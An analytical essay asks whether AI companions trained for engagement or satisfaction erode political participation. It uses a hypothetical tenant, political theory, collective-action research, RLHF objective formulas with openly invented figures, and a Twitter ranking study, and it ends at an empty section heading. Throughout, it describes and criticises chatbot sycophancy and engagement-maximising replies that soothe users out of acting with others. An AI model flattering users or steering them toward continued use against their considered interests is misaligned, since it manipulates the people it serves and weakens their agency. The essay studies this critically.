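# AI companions built for engagement and their effect on political participation

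## The question and the argument behind it

Conversational AI is software, built on a large language model, that people talk with in ordinary language. Many people use it for work or to look things up, and many also use it for company. Since about 2025, some writers have asked how using it for company affects democratic life. Companies train or select these systems to keep users engaged and satisfied. The question is whether such systems could make people less likely to vote, organise or act together.

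Suppose a tenant in a block of thirty flats gets a letter raising her rent by a fifth. She is furious, and after work she tells a chatbot about it. It immediately writes a long reply, saying that the rise sounds unfair and anyone would be upset, explaining how notice periods usually work, and drafting a letter to the landlord. She changes a line of the draft but never sends it. By eleven she feels calmer. Over the next few weeks she talks to the chatbot about the rent most evenings, along with her job and her sister. Several neighbours got the same letter on the same morning, but she has never spoken to them about it, and some of them may be typing into chatbots too. Nobody calls a meeting, and the rent goes up.

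The tenant would probably give the chatbot a good rating, but she and her neighbours both lost a conversation on the stairs. It is much less clear that the chatbot was the reason. She might otherwise have spent those evenings watching television, and a different reply from the chatbot on the first night might have led her to knock on her neighbours' doors. The setting, at least, is realistic. *All the Lonely People* (Garofalo and Vecchione, 2025) reports that people who use chatbots for emotional support repeatedly said they turned to them when they were alone, often late at night.

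### Assistants, companions and tuning

Replika and Character.AI, the best-known companion apps, offer characters that users befriend, confide in or date. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are marketed for drafting, coding and answering questions, but people also use them for company. Data & Society's *Social Snacks* describes a man named Trevor who built an AI girlfriend on a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription and thought of her as the "diet" version of the relationship he wanted.

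For this reason, a product's label is a poor guide to whether people use it for companionship. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), the report of a workshop that Stanford organised with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) likewise counts any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended. AI companionship here means the use of conversational AI for company, emotional support, friendship or romance, on any product. The tenant's use of AI in the evenings meets this definition, although she would not say that she has an AI companion.

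Language models are trained in two broad stages. In the first, developers train the model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which yields a program that can continue almost any passage but is an erratic conversational partner. In the second, people compare two or more replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. Developers use those judgments to train another model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate a given reply. They then adjust the language model over many rounds so that its replies score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up, can feed the same process. A company can also choose between models without retraining them, by giving two versions to different groups of users and keeping the one that does better on whatever the company measures. It may measure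 satisfaction, meaning a user's approval of a reply or session at or near the time, or engagement, meaning observed use, such as time spent, messages sent and how often people come back. Because people often like to hear that they are right, either measure can reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant.

### The five premises

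Writers who hold the worry rarely set it out step by step. Written as an argument, it needs five premises:

1. Developers train conversational AI, or select among versions of it, on engagement or satisfaction.
2. Systems trained in this way take up users' time and replace some of their contact with other people.
3. This weakens what brings people into politics: ties, information, time and discontent.
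4. Nothing else that conversational AI does makes up the loss.
5. The resulting fall in participation is a loss of political agency and not merely a free choice.

Political participation here means acts intended to influence public decisions, such as voting, contacting officials, signing petitions and protesting. Political agency is a person's capacity to form their own political judgments and act on them, alone or with others, with some chance of having an effect. If all five premises hold, a company can reduce its users' political agency without intending to and without putting any political content in the product.

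The third premise combines four mechanisms, which the tenant's case helps to separate. The first is ties. People often join things because someone they know asks them to, and she knows nobody in the building. The second is time, because she can't spend the same evening with the chatbot and at a meeting. The third is information. She may well learn more housing law from the chatbot than any neighbour could have told her, but never find out that the flat below got the same letter, the one fact that would change her position. The fourth is discontent. Her anger about the rent was her reason to do something about it, and most of that anger has gone by eleven each night, though most people would call the relief a benefit.

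That last mechanism depends only partly on the second premise. If the tenant had no human company to lose, the chatbot would have displaced nothing, but it could still have soothed her out of acting. So evidence that chatbots leave people's social lives intact would weaken the argument but not refute it.

The argument also differs from the better-known fears about AI and politics. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, predicts three longer-term risks: efforts to replace political communication with AI, a growing concentration of wealth and power, and the further decline of trustworthy sources of information. Others worry about persuasion, and Knox and colleagues expect that companions could be more persuasive than ordinary chatbots because they hold intimate information about users. The tenant's chatbot, however, has not persuaded her of anything,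 and its legal information may be entirely accurate.

### Where the worry comes from

The idea that comfort can keep people politically passive, as repression does, is much older than computers. In *Democracy in America*, Alexis de Tocqueville argued in 1840 that the old words "despotism" and "tyranny" did not fit the kind of oppression democratic nations had to fear. He pictured a crowd of equal individuals, each absorbed in small pleasures and a stranger to the fate of the rest. "An immense and tutelary power" stood over them, provided for their security, managed their main concerns and spared them the trouble of thinking. It would rarely force people to act, but would usually keep them from acting. He thought elections would not cure this condition, because citizens would shake off their dependence just long enough to choose a master and then relapse. He also expected them to choose badly,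 because they had given up governing themselves in smaller matters.

Tocqueville's guardian differs from a chatbot in one respect, since it was a central government that insisted on being the sole provider of its people's happiness, and no AI company holds that position. *Tocqueville on Servants, Servitude, and Impersonal Domination* (Halikias 2025) reads him more broadly, as describing impersonal discipline by public opinion and the market as well as by the state. On that reading, a commercial product could play a part. Tocqueville also wrote that the tutelary power would resemble a parent's authority if it aimed to prepare people for adulthood, but that it tries to keep them children. This distinction works well as a test for chatbots. One can ask whether a chatbot leaves the tenant better able to deal with her landlord or only more comfortable.

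Tocqueville's remedies were associations, in which private citizens combine into bodies too strong for anyone to push around, and the free press, a weapon that "the weakest and loneliest of them all may use". The press worked, in his view, because it carried one person's complaint to everybody else. A tenant's complaint to a chatbot reaches nobody else, though an optimist could still compare conversational AI to the press because it helps an isolated person write a letter or petition.

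A century later the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton moved the suspicion from governments to media. In a 1948 essay on mass communication they described the "narcotizing dysfunction" of the press and radio. A citizen who takes in a lot of news about public problems, and perhaps discusses what should be done, can come to mistake knowing about a problem for doing something about it. The citizen has a clear conscience but no time left for organised action. Lazarsfeld and Merton called this a dysfunction because they assumed that a large mass of inert citizens is not in a modern society's interest, and they left open how far the effect reached. Of the older sources, theirs comes closest to the case of the tenant's unsent letter. She has discussed the rent thoroughly and has a draft, and she feels that she has made a start.

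The part of the argument about social ties comes from Robert Putnam, a political scientist at Harvard. In an interview for CNN's *Disconnected* (2025), he recalled that his research in Italy had seemed to show that the quality of democracy depended on how connected people were with one another, and that he came home worried about his own country. In *Bowling Alone*, Putnam (1995) argued that Americans were losing social capital, meaning the networks, norms and trust that let people coordinate for mutual benefit. More Americans than ever were bowling, but fewer were bowling in leagues, where they talked over beer and pizza and occasionally discussed civic matters. He listed technology that was "privatizing" leisure as one possible cause. He reasoned in economic terms that electronic entertainment satisfies each person's tastes more fully but lacks the benefits that older, more sociable pastimes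 had for everyone else, and he wondered whether technology was "driving a wedge between our individual interests and our collective interests". A chatbot's rating button records only the individual interests.

Putnam said it was only his "hunch" that meeting in an electronic forum was no substitute for meeting in a bowling alley, and he warned against romanticising the civic life of the 1950s. A year later, in *The Strange Disappearance of Civic America*, he blamed television for the decline in civic life, a claim that other scholars went on to test. He also observed that organisations that ask members only to write a cheque or read a newsletter can be powerful in Washington, but they connect members to a cause without connecting them to each other. The same distinction matters for any claim that chatbots help people take part, because a chatbot can help the tenant sign an online petition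 without introducing her to the neighbours in the flat below.

In 2025 several writers applied this line of thought to AI companionship. De Alencar (2025), in *AI Emotional Dependency and the Quiet Erosion of Democratic Life*, argued that companions that offer instant empathy and never disagree reduce the incentive to deal with real people, which takes more effort, and that democracy needs citizens who have practice doing so. The essay rests on social theory and offers no data. Knox and colleagues put the idea in a more testable form. They hypothesize that as AI systems make up a larger share of a person's relationships, less of the influence on that person comes from other humans, which could weaken the social pressure that changes norms and dull awareness of other people's suffering.

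By 2026, magazines with quite different politics had taken up the theme. Jacobin's *Movements Need the Critical Thinking That AI Destroys* (2026) is about what happens to struggles against oppression when sycophantic chatbots replace human conversation partners, and UnHerd proposed *Talking Alone* as the sequel to Putnam's *Bowling Alone*.

These writers' predictions differ. Tocqueville's citizens are docile, and so is the tenant. Hansen-Staszyński (2025), in *Artificial companionship and societal resilience*, instead expects compulsive chatbot use to deepen loneliness in vulnerable people, and lonely people to drift towards aggression, extremism and antidemocratic attitudes. He calls this causal chain partly speculative. If it holds, some heavy users would become more politically active in ways few would welcome, and a simple count of participation would misleadingly show an improvement.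 *Tocqueville and Artificial Intelligence, Part II* argues that the comfort is unlikely to last. It claims that loneliness made Americans a nation of joiners, and predicts that people will tire of AI companions much as they tired of streaming television during the pandemic and went out for a walk.

### Facts and values

The first four premises are factual, so evidence could show any of them to be false, and the argument as stated fails if the first or the fourth is false. Each causal claim among them depends on a comparison, so Tappin's question in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, "Compared to what?", applies every time. Knox and colleagues use two comparisons, a world without the AI companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one, and these can give different answers. The tenant may have given up only television to talk to the chatbot, and still have lost a good deal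 compared with talking to one that asked, on the second or third evening, whether her neighbours were in the same position.

The fourth premise needs some judgment as well as measurement, because the gains and losses differ in kind. Chatbots explain the law, draft objections, and let a shy person rehearse a difficult conversation. A survey can't measure how many better-informed letters make up for one meeting that never took place.

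The fifth premise is about values. People are entitled to ignore politics, and many are content to do so. If the tenant prefers quiet evenings to sitting on a tenants' committee, telling her she has lost something is presumptuous. The usual reply is that she never made that choice, because she did not know about the other letters and nobody asked whether she wanted her anger soothed away. What users knew, and whether they still approve once they know more, can be investigated and is relevant, but it does not settle the question. Someone who thinks that a person owes politics nothing, and loses nothing by ignoring it, can accept the first four premises and reject the fifth.

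## Political agency, participation and collective action

The tenant never sent her letter, and according to the fifth premise, inaction like hers can be a loss of political agency and not merely a free choice. Testing that premise requires separating what people do in politics from what they are able to do. People may be capable of acting and still stay at home on election day, or may sign forty petitions a year without knowing what the petitions say.

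*Would the Dream of Political Equality Turn out to Be a Nightmare?* (Verba, 2003) counts voting, protest, contact with officials, campaign work, donations and community activity as political participation. Because these are all acts, researchers can count them in surveys. Verba and fellow political scientists Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady wrote in The American Prospect that citizens use such acts to let officials know what they need and to give officials a reason to respond. Officials learn very little about those needs from a vote, although it puts pressure on them. They learn a good deal from a letter about a broken lift but feel almost no pressure to act on it.

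Collective action overlaps with participation. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) uses a widely used definition from Wright and colleagues, under which a group member engages in collective action whenever she acts as a representative of the group to improve the condition of the whole group. That would cover a woman who signs a petition alone. Here the term means only acts that people take together to improve a group's condition, because the tenant and her neighbours failed to act together. A rent strike against a private landlord is collective action even if no public decision is at stake. A letter to a councillor about one's own parking permit is participation but not collective action.

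Political agency is a capacity, and people can lack it in different ways. A man who repeats whatever he heard last lacks judgment. A carer who can't leave the house in the evening may lack the means to act, and a voter in a rigged election has no prospect of affecting the result, however carefully she has thought about her vote. Verba likewise separates the right to take part from the capacity to do so, and both from actually speaking up and getting a response. Political efficacy differs from agency because it is a belief, possibly mistaken, about one's own understanding and the system's responsiveness.

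Recent writers on AI use similar ideas. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) defines human agency as people's capacity to pursue the goals they value in the way they desire. *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) stresses the capacity to reflect on one's interests and choose without manipulation. Agency in these senses is much harder to measure than turnout, although researchers have looked for signs of disempowerment in chat logs.

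### Why people stay out of politics

Verba, Schlozman and Brady developed the civic voluntarism model in the 1990s to explain why richer and better-educated people take part in politics more. Wikisum's *Brady, Verba, and Schlozman*, a page of graduate students' notes, lists their three reasons why people don't take part: they can't, they don't want to, or nobody asked them.

Political participation depends on resources, which *Beyond SES* (Brady, Verba and Schlozman, 1995) identifies as time, money and civic skills, meaning the ability to communicate and organise. The study surveyed more than 15,000 Americans, then interviewed 2,517 of them at length. People in the poorest fifth were about three-fifths as likely to vote as people in the richest tenth, half as likely to protest or contact an official, and one-tenth as likely to give money to a campaign. Free time was unrelated to income and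 depended instead on whether people had a job, a working spouse or small children. An evening habit of watching television or talking to a chatbot therefore uses up the one political resource that poor people have about as much of as rich people.

People learn civic skills largely outside politics. Somebody who organises a school book fair learns to run a meeting and chase volunteers, and can later do the same for a campaign. Workplaces, clubs and churches give people this kind of practice and put them in touch with others who may ask them to do something political. But recruiters tend to ask the people most likely to say yes. Verba found that both American parties sought donations from their wealthier supporters, so recruitment on the whole widened the gap between active and inactive citizens.

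Under this model, the chatbot has mixed effects on the tenant's political participation. It drafted a competent letter for her, so while she has access to it, it makes up for a skill she lacks. It also took up her evenings, leaving her less time to participate. It could have suggested that she attend a meeting, but unlike a neighbour recruiting her in person, it wouldn't notice if she didn't go.

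### Why collective action is fragile

Even people with the time, the skills and a shared grievance often fail to act together. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group wins something that all its members enjoy, including those who did nothing, each member has a reason to leave the work to the others, which is known as the free-rider problem.

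Suppose the tenant used to pay £1,000 a month, the rise costs her £2,400 a year, and twenty households got the same letter. If her joining a tenants' group would raise the chance of defeating the rise by two percentage points, she can expect to gain 0.02 × £2,400, or £48, and the twenty households together can expect to gain £960. If she values the few evenings she would spend at meetings at more than £48 but less than £960, she does better to stay at home, even though the households as a whole would gain from her going. In general, suppose success is worth *b* to each of *n* people, and one person's joining raises the chance of success by *p* but takes time and effort she values at *c*. She gains by joining only if *pb* is greater than *c*, but the group gains whenever *npb* is greater than *c*. In large groups *p* is usually tiny, and Olson concluded that such groups need compulsion or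 a benefit reserved for contributors.

An enjoyable chatbot raises *c* because it makes the evening the tenant gives up more pleasant. If she was already almost indifferent between going out and staying home, a small improvement in her evenings at home could be enough to keep her there, even if she cares about her rent as much as before.

Olson's arithmetic alone predicts far less protest than occurs. In-Mind's *Complementing Individualism with The Social Identity Approach* contrasts the older picture of protesters as rational calculators with a newer one, in which shared identity helps relatively powerless people perceive, feel and act as a group. The newer picture is van Zomeren and colleagues' social identity model of collective action, in which people protest when they see or feel an injustice to their group, believe the group can do something about it, and identify with the group. Identity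 also contributes to the other two conditions, since a woman who doesn't think of herself as one of the building's tenants won't see the landlord's treatment of them as a wrong to her group or believe that her group can win.

To test the model, they pooled 182 effects from earlier studies. The table gives the average correlations with collective action. A correlation of 0 means no relation, 1 means a perfect one, and .30 is conventionally medium-sized. "Sudden" disadvantages include a new tax or a rise in tuition fees, while "structural" ones, such as discrimination, are part of how a society is organised.

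| Predictor | All studies | Intentions to act | Behaviour | Sudden disadvantage | Structural disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice | .35 | .36 | .21 | .41 | .28 |
| Efficacy | .34 | .36 | .25 | .39 | .25 |
| Identity | .38 | .37 | .30 | .40 | .39 |

The behaviour column is the most relevant to whether people act, and its numbers are the smallest. Squaring them shows that each predictor accounts for only about 4 to 9 per cent of the differences in what people did or reported having done. Agostini and van Zomeren (2021), in the online supplement to a larger synthesis, found almost the same figures for behaviour across 403 samples: .25 for injustice, .24 for efficacy and .30 for identity. They added moral conviction as a fourth motive.

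The evidence for causation is weaker than these averages may suggest. In the 2008 synthesis, van Zomeren and colleagues found similar effects in studies that allowed causal conclusions and studies that did not, and took this as support for all three causes. By the stricter count in the 2021 supplement, only six to nine effects per motive allowed a causal reading, while more than two hundred each for injustice, efficacy and identity did not. Participation may also strengthen these motives, since people may come home from a march feeling angrier, more capable and more attached to the group.

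Felt injustice, such as anger or resentment, correlated with collective action at .49, while the judgment that something was unfair correlated at .34. If a conversation removes the tenant's anger but leaves her judgment intact, it removes the part more closely tied to action. How comfort affects anger is a question for experiments on emotion.

The anger also has to be about the group. Earlier research on deprivation, which van Zomeren and colleagues review, found that people who feel worse off as individuals are less likely to act collectively than people who feel that their group is worse off. People who face a sudden disadvantage, such as a rent rise, usually don't share an identity beforehand. They have to discover that the same thing has happened to others. Until the tenant learns this, she is angry only about her own rent.

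### Five hard cases

Suppose a retired electrician has stopped voting and doesn't miss it. He follows the news a little and finds all the local candidates tolerable. His participation has fallen, but nothing suggests that his agency has. If the council proposed closing his bus route and he turned up to object, that would show he had been able to act all along.

Sensible advice from a chatbot can increase one person's agency while reducing other people's. For example, a woman who has run a climate group for six years sleeps badly and has begun to dread the telephone. She asks a chatbot what to do, and it advises her to stop for a while, as her doctor and sister have. She resigns. Participation and collective action both fall, but her own agency probably rises, since exhausted people judge and act badly. Agency also includes acting with others, so the other members may lose some of theirs if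 they get less done without their organiser.

A voter who follows a chatbot's recommendation still participates, and participates more than before if she would otherwise have stayed at home. Voters have long relied on party labels, newspapers and better-informed spouses. She forms her own judgment with some help if she tells the chatbot what she cares about, reads its comparison of the candidates and can defend her choice, but she hands that judgment over if she only asks for a name and copies it onto the ballot. Handing it over reduces her agency if she used to make up her own mind, and hardly changes it if she used to tick the first name on the list. Enríquez and colleagues make the same distinction, arguing that AI should inform and enable choices, not make them.

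Suppose a man sets up an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, to find petitions he would probably agree with and file them in his name. He reads none of them. His participation has risen sharply if we count petitions, though one could say that he acted only once, when he set up the agent. His agency has fallen if he used to read and choose petitions himself, and other people's falls a little if officials learn to ignore petitions. If he had instead told the agent to object to any building on the flood plain, and to show him each objection, he would be more like a client instructing a lawyer. Sharp and colleagues worry more generally that automated political action may come to shape what passes for the "public will", but they also expect that agents could strengthen grassroots groups by drafting proposals and managing campaigns.

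Someone who posts about politics every day but never does anything offline is harder to classify. Her posts count as participation if she intends them to influence a public decision, but not if she only wants to amuse her friends. They can count even though they are online, since Agostini and van Zomeren found that injustice, efficacy and identity predict online action about as well as offline action. Her participation may therefore not have fallen. Her agency has fallen if posting replaced something more likely to work, perhaps because it leaves her with the clear conscience that Lazarsfeld and Merton described, or if she has lost touch with anyone she could act with. To tell whether either has fallen, one would have to know what she did before.

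A survey of votes, memberships and petitions would count the electrician and the climate organiser as losses and the man with the agent as a gain. All three results would be wrong as measures of agency, so a fall in turnout would not establish the fifth premise, even if AI companionship clearly caused it.

### The free-choice objection

People in a free society don't have to account for missing a political meeting. Verba, who spent his career worrying about unequal participation, accepts this. He thinks it may violate the norm of equal voice if a woman misses a town meeting because she can't afford a babysitter. If she stays home to watch her favourite programme, she has lost no civic right or opportunity. It is hard to see why an AI companion should be treated differently from the programme. Novels, gardens, football and small children also keep people from meetings, and people don't call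 them threats to political agency. The pleasure of a companion may matter far more to a lonely person than a vote that will almost certainly not change the result.

Every taste has causes, including the taste for politics, which people often get from their parents or a charismatic friend, so a company's part in shaping a preference isn't enough to discount it. By Olson's arithmetic, the tenant seems to make no mistake when she chooses a pleasant evening over £48 of expected rent. Those who find her choice sad often enjoy politics themselves, and they may be mistaking their own pastime for everyone's duty. Verba also recalls the political theorist Robert Dahl's argument that although people may not know their own best interests, it is hard to find anyone who knows them better.

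A defender of the premise could answer that abstaining affects other people. In the survey by Verba and his colleagues, poorer and less-educated citizens sent officials less than a quarter as many political messages, on average, as richer and better-educated ones. When they did write, they were more than twice as likely to write about needs such as jobs, housing and health, so officials heard more from well-off people who wanted to cut social programmes than from badly-off people who wanted to expand them. Widespread withdrawal therefore does serious harm, but the harm falls on everyone who shares the absent citizens' needs. It doesn't show that a particular person who stayed at home lost any of her own agency.

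The philosopher Jon Elster gave a reason to doubt some preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. An adaptive preference, in Elster's sense, shifts to fit what a person thinks she can get, without her choosing or noticing the shift. Elster distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the option becomes available again.

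Some political apathy resembles what Elster calls sour grapes, in which people stop wanting what they believe they can't have. Verba notes that people with few resources may lose interest in what they cannot influence. A tenant who stopped caring about the rent because she had concluded that nobody ever beats the landlord might quickly change her mind on learning that twenty households got the same letter. But many people who enjoy an AI companion are free to attend the tenants' meeting and believe it might achieve something, and they would still rather stay in. Elster's idea gives no grounds for doubting that preference.

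Earlier writers had looked for power in who won open disputes, or in who kept disputes off the agenda. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes added a third dimension. He argued that power can also shape what people want, so that they accept their situation because they see it as natural or can't imagine another. On this view, the absence of complaint proves very little. Van Zomeren and colleagues similarly observe that disadvantaged groups may come to see long-standing inequalities as natural. Such power need not be deliberate. Lukes argued that a drug company selling a dangerous product still exercises power if it didn't know about the danger but could have found out. A chatbot company that never meant to pacify anyone is in a similar position once it has reason to check whether its product does so.

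Lukes's account still fits this case only loosely. He had in mind power that works against the interests of the people subject to it. The landlord benefits from the tenant's calm but did not build the chatbot, and the company that built it gains nothing from her rent and only wants her to keep using it. Lukes's account would apply more directly if users became passive about something the company cares about, such as how governments regulate AI.

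A well-known danger of both ideas is that they let anyone dismiss preferences they dislike. If contentment can be a symptom of domination, then neither contentment nor complaint counts against the theory. Verba and his colleagues found that less-advantaged Americans, mostly religious opponents of abortion, had become more active than their resources predicted. A left-wing theorist could say that somebody had distracted them from their economic interests, and a right-wing theorist could say the same of students at a climate march. Whoever decides which preferences are real has a good deal of power, which is also a reason for caution about letting an AI system steer people towards civic life.

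### When a fall in participation is a loss

A usable criterion for when conversational AI erodes a person's political agency has to allow for manipulated or adaptive preferences without appointing someone to judge other people's interests. One criterion that comes close is that the AI causes a lasting decline in her capacity or disposition to act politically, and she would not endorse that decline on reflection.

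A fall in political agency counts only if it is lasting, which excludes a quiet evening or an organiser's six months of rest. Agency includes capacity, meaning skills, time, information and contacts. It also includes disposition, because a person can keep all her skills but stop using them when something she cares about is at stake. The fall is measured against what would have happened without the system, so a nineteen-year-old who would otherwise have become involved in student politics can count even though she had no habit of participating to lose.

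To endorse a fall in her participation on reflection, a person must know that it happened, roughly how it came about and what else she could have done, and still approve. The tenant can't do that until somebody tells her about the other letters. She could then be asked whether she is glad she spent those weeks as she did. If she doesn't mind, the free-choice objection holds, whatever Tocqueville would have thought of her. If she says she would have gone downstairs on the first morning, the calm evenings look much less like a choice. Even then, one missed meeting is not a lasting fall, and it would matter what she does about the next letter. The same question applies to a man whose social media feed kept him furious and marching for a year, since he may not endorse that either.

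People who say on reflection that they don't want to take part in politics may be sincere even if they have only adapted to what seems possible, like the fox who decides he doesn't like the grapes he can't reach. Elster's sign of reversal helps to some extent. Researchers could ask people again after several weeks away from the chatbot, or just after a neighbour has invited them to a meeting with some chance of success, and see whether the answer changes. If it stays the same in both cases, the preference has a good claim to be the person's own. The neighbours may still wish the person had come, and they lose some of their own ability to act collectively when the person stays away.

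## Training for engagement and training for satisfaction

To find out whether the tenant endorses her quiet evenings on reflection, somebody would have to tell her about the neighbours' letters and ask her some weeks later. A chatbot company can more quickly check whether she pressed the thumbs-up, how many messages she sent and whether she came back the next evening. The argument's first premise is that developers train conversational AI on such measures, or use them to choose between versions. This matters only if the replies that do best on these measures differ from the ones she would endorse later, which depends on what exactly a developer maximises.

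### Two objectives

Developers who train for satisfaction adjust the model to raise an average score, and subtract a penalty for changing the model too much:

$$J_{\text{sat}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the language model in training, which assigns a probability to each possible reply $y$ to a conversation $x$. $D$ is the collection of conversations that developers train on, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The score $r(x,y)$ comes from the reward model, also called a preference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, $\pi_0$, and is zero when they are identical. $\beta$ sets how heavily this drift is penalized. Without the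 penalty, training tends to produce strange replies that score highly only because of errors in the reward model.

An engagement objective adds up what users do over time:

$$J_{\text{eng}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}e_t\Big]$$

Here $t$ is the number of evenings from tonight, and $e_t$ is the engagement on evening $t$, such as the number of messages a user sends. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later engagement count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a message tomorrow counts for nine-tenths of a message tonight. The average is over what users do when they talk to the model $\pi$. Discounted sums are standard in reinforcement learning, but a company can pursue the same goal without writing down a formula, by releasing whichever version brings more people back.

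The satisfaction objective scores each reply on its own, while the engagement objective scores a reply by everything the user does afterwards. In practice they overlap, because developers can train a reward model to predict any signal. If it predicts whether the user will keep talking, the satisfaction formula becomes a formula for engagement. Neither formula includes reflective endorsement, which users can give only once they know how the system has affected them.

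### Scoring two replies to the tenant

Suppose the model can send the tenant one of two replies on the first evening. Both say that the rent rise sounds unfair and anyone would be upset. The "talk" reply then asks her to say more about how the landlord has treated her. The "association" reply suggests she ask her neighbours whether they got the same letter, and tells her how to reach a local tenants' association. The numbers in this table are invented.

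| | Talk reply | Association reply |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who prefer it, out of 100 | 55 | 45 |
| Reward model's score | 0.2 | 0 |
| Messages she sends tonight | 12 | 8 |
| Messages she sends on each later evening | 12 | 5 |
| Discounted total of messages, with γ = 0.9 | 120 | 53 |
| Her approval three months later, out of 10, once she knows about the other letters | 3 | 8 |

The scores follow from the raters' votes, because developers commonly fit reward models so that a gap of 0.2 corresponds to a 55–45 split. The satisfaction objective is highest when the model sends each reply in proportion to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the starting model sends each reply half the time and β is 0.1, the talk reply becomes $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the association reply. The trained model therefore sends the talk reply 88 per cent of the time, although only 55 per cent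 of raters preferred it.

The engagement objective also selects the talk reply, which scores 12/(1 − 0.9), or 120, because she sends twelve messages every evening. The association reply scores 8 + (0.9 × 5)/(1 − 0.9), or 53, because she sends fewer messages when she spends some evenings with her neighbours. The tenants' association loses a member even if nobody at the company has a view about rents or knows that the landlord exists.

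These results depend on the numbers used. If ten raters changed sides, satisfaction training would favour the association reply as strongly as it now favours the other one. Paid raters reading a stranger's complaint may well prefer practical advice to another question. Engagement training would also favour the association reply if the tenant sent more than about 12.4 messages per later evening, which might happen if the association gave her letters and minutes to write. Neither objective inherently works against collective action, but each can favour the wrong reply because neither calculation includes the table's bottom row.

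### Why use is a poor guide to what people want

A company could make this mistake even if it wanted only happy users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who kindly refills a guest's empty bowl of crisps when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. The paper models each user as two selves. The impulsive "system 1" moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The far-sighted "system 2" decides whether to visit the platform, and can end the visit only when system 1 isn't hooked. Kleinberg and his colleagues had posts and videos in mind, but an item could equally be a chatbot's reply.

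The model has four quantities. An item is worth $\bar v$ to system 2 on average, and whatever the user would otherwise be doing is worth $W$. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability $q$. Each item hooks system 1 with probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". The expected length of a visit, $\mathbb{E}[T]$, and its expected net value to system 2, $\mathbb{E}[S]$, are then

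$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The term with $q$ covers the part of the visit that system 2 wants. The term with $p$ covers the items the user consumes after system 2 wants to stop, each of which lowers the visit's value to her by $W$. If the expected value would be negative, she stays away and both quantities are zero.

Take invented values of 1.5 for $\bar v$ and 1 for $W$, and suppose the company tries two changes to the same product.

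| Version | q | p | Expected length | Expected value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 items | 2.5 |
| Holds her considered interest for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 items | 3.0 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.5 | 6 items | 1.5 |

Both changes lengthen the visit by one item, so they would score equally on a test that measured only length, although one helps the user and the other hurts her. If the company keeps raising $p$, visits lengthen until they reach 7.5 items, when $p$ is about 0.71. Past that point a visit is no longer worth making, so the user goes abruptly from her longest visits to none. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the same change can make content both more moreish and more valuable, so they don't conclude that moreish content is always bad.

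In their model, the far-sighted self is the real one, a value judgment that a defender of free choice could dispute. The model also assumes that users can estimate what a visit is worth to them, which the tenant can't do. She may have no trouble closing the app, so $p$ could be zero, but she misjudges $W$. She thinks she is giving up an evening of television, worth 1, but if talking to the neighbours would have been worth 2, every reply worth 1.5 leaves her worse off. A thumbs-up doesn't correct this, because she rates the conversation against the alternatives she knows about. Both impulse and ignorance can lead users to engage in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Their satisfaction ratings differ from that reflective judgment mainly because they rate the conversation before they know what they have missed.

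Users who notice the problem can try to retrain the algorithm by ignoring what they don't want, but this takes discipline. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of a listener who wants calm music for work on a service that profits from long sessions. Suppose lively tracks keep her listening three times as long as calm ones. By the paper's formula, even if she accepts every calm track, she must turn down more than two-thirds of the lively ones before the algorithm gets more listening time by playing calm music.

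Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) found evidence that a real service, Twitter, had drifted away from what its users said they wanted. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, they recruited 806 users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about them, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

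The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets ordinarily vary, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. Users wanted the engagement-ranked tweets very slightly more overall (0.06), but wanted the political ones less (−0.18). Political tweets in the engagement ranking expressed much more anger (0.75), and the ranked tweets made users feel worse about their political opponents (−0.17). Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the service, even though it selected political tweets that users said they wanted less.

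The finding applies only partly to the tenant's case. It confirms that maximising engagement can give people political content they say they don't want, but that content made them angrier, whereas the worry about chatbots is that they calm people down. Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, which reduced anger and partisanship, mostly by removing tweets from the other side. They had only about twenty tweets per person, so a full-scale version might do better. But asking people what they want to see is closer to measuring satisfaction than reflective endorsement, and in this study it narrowed what they saw.

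### What companion apps have done

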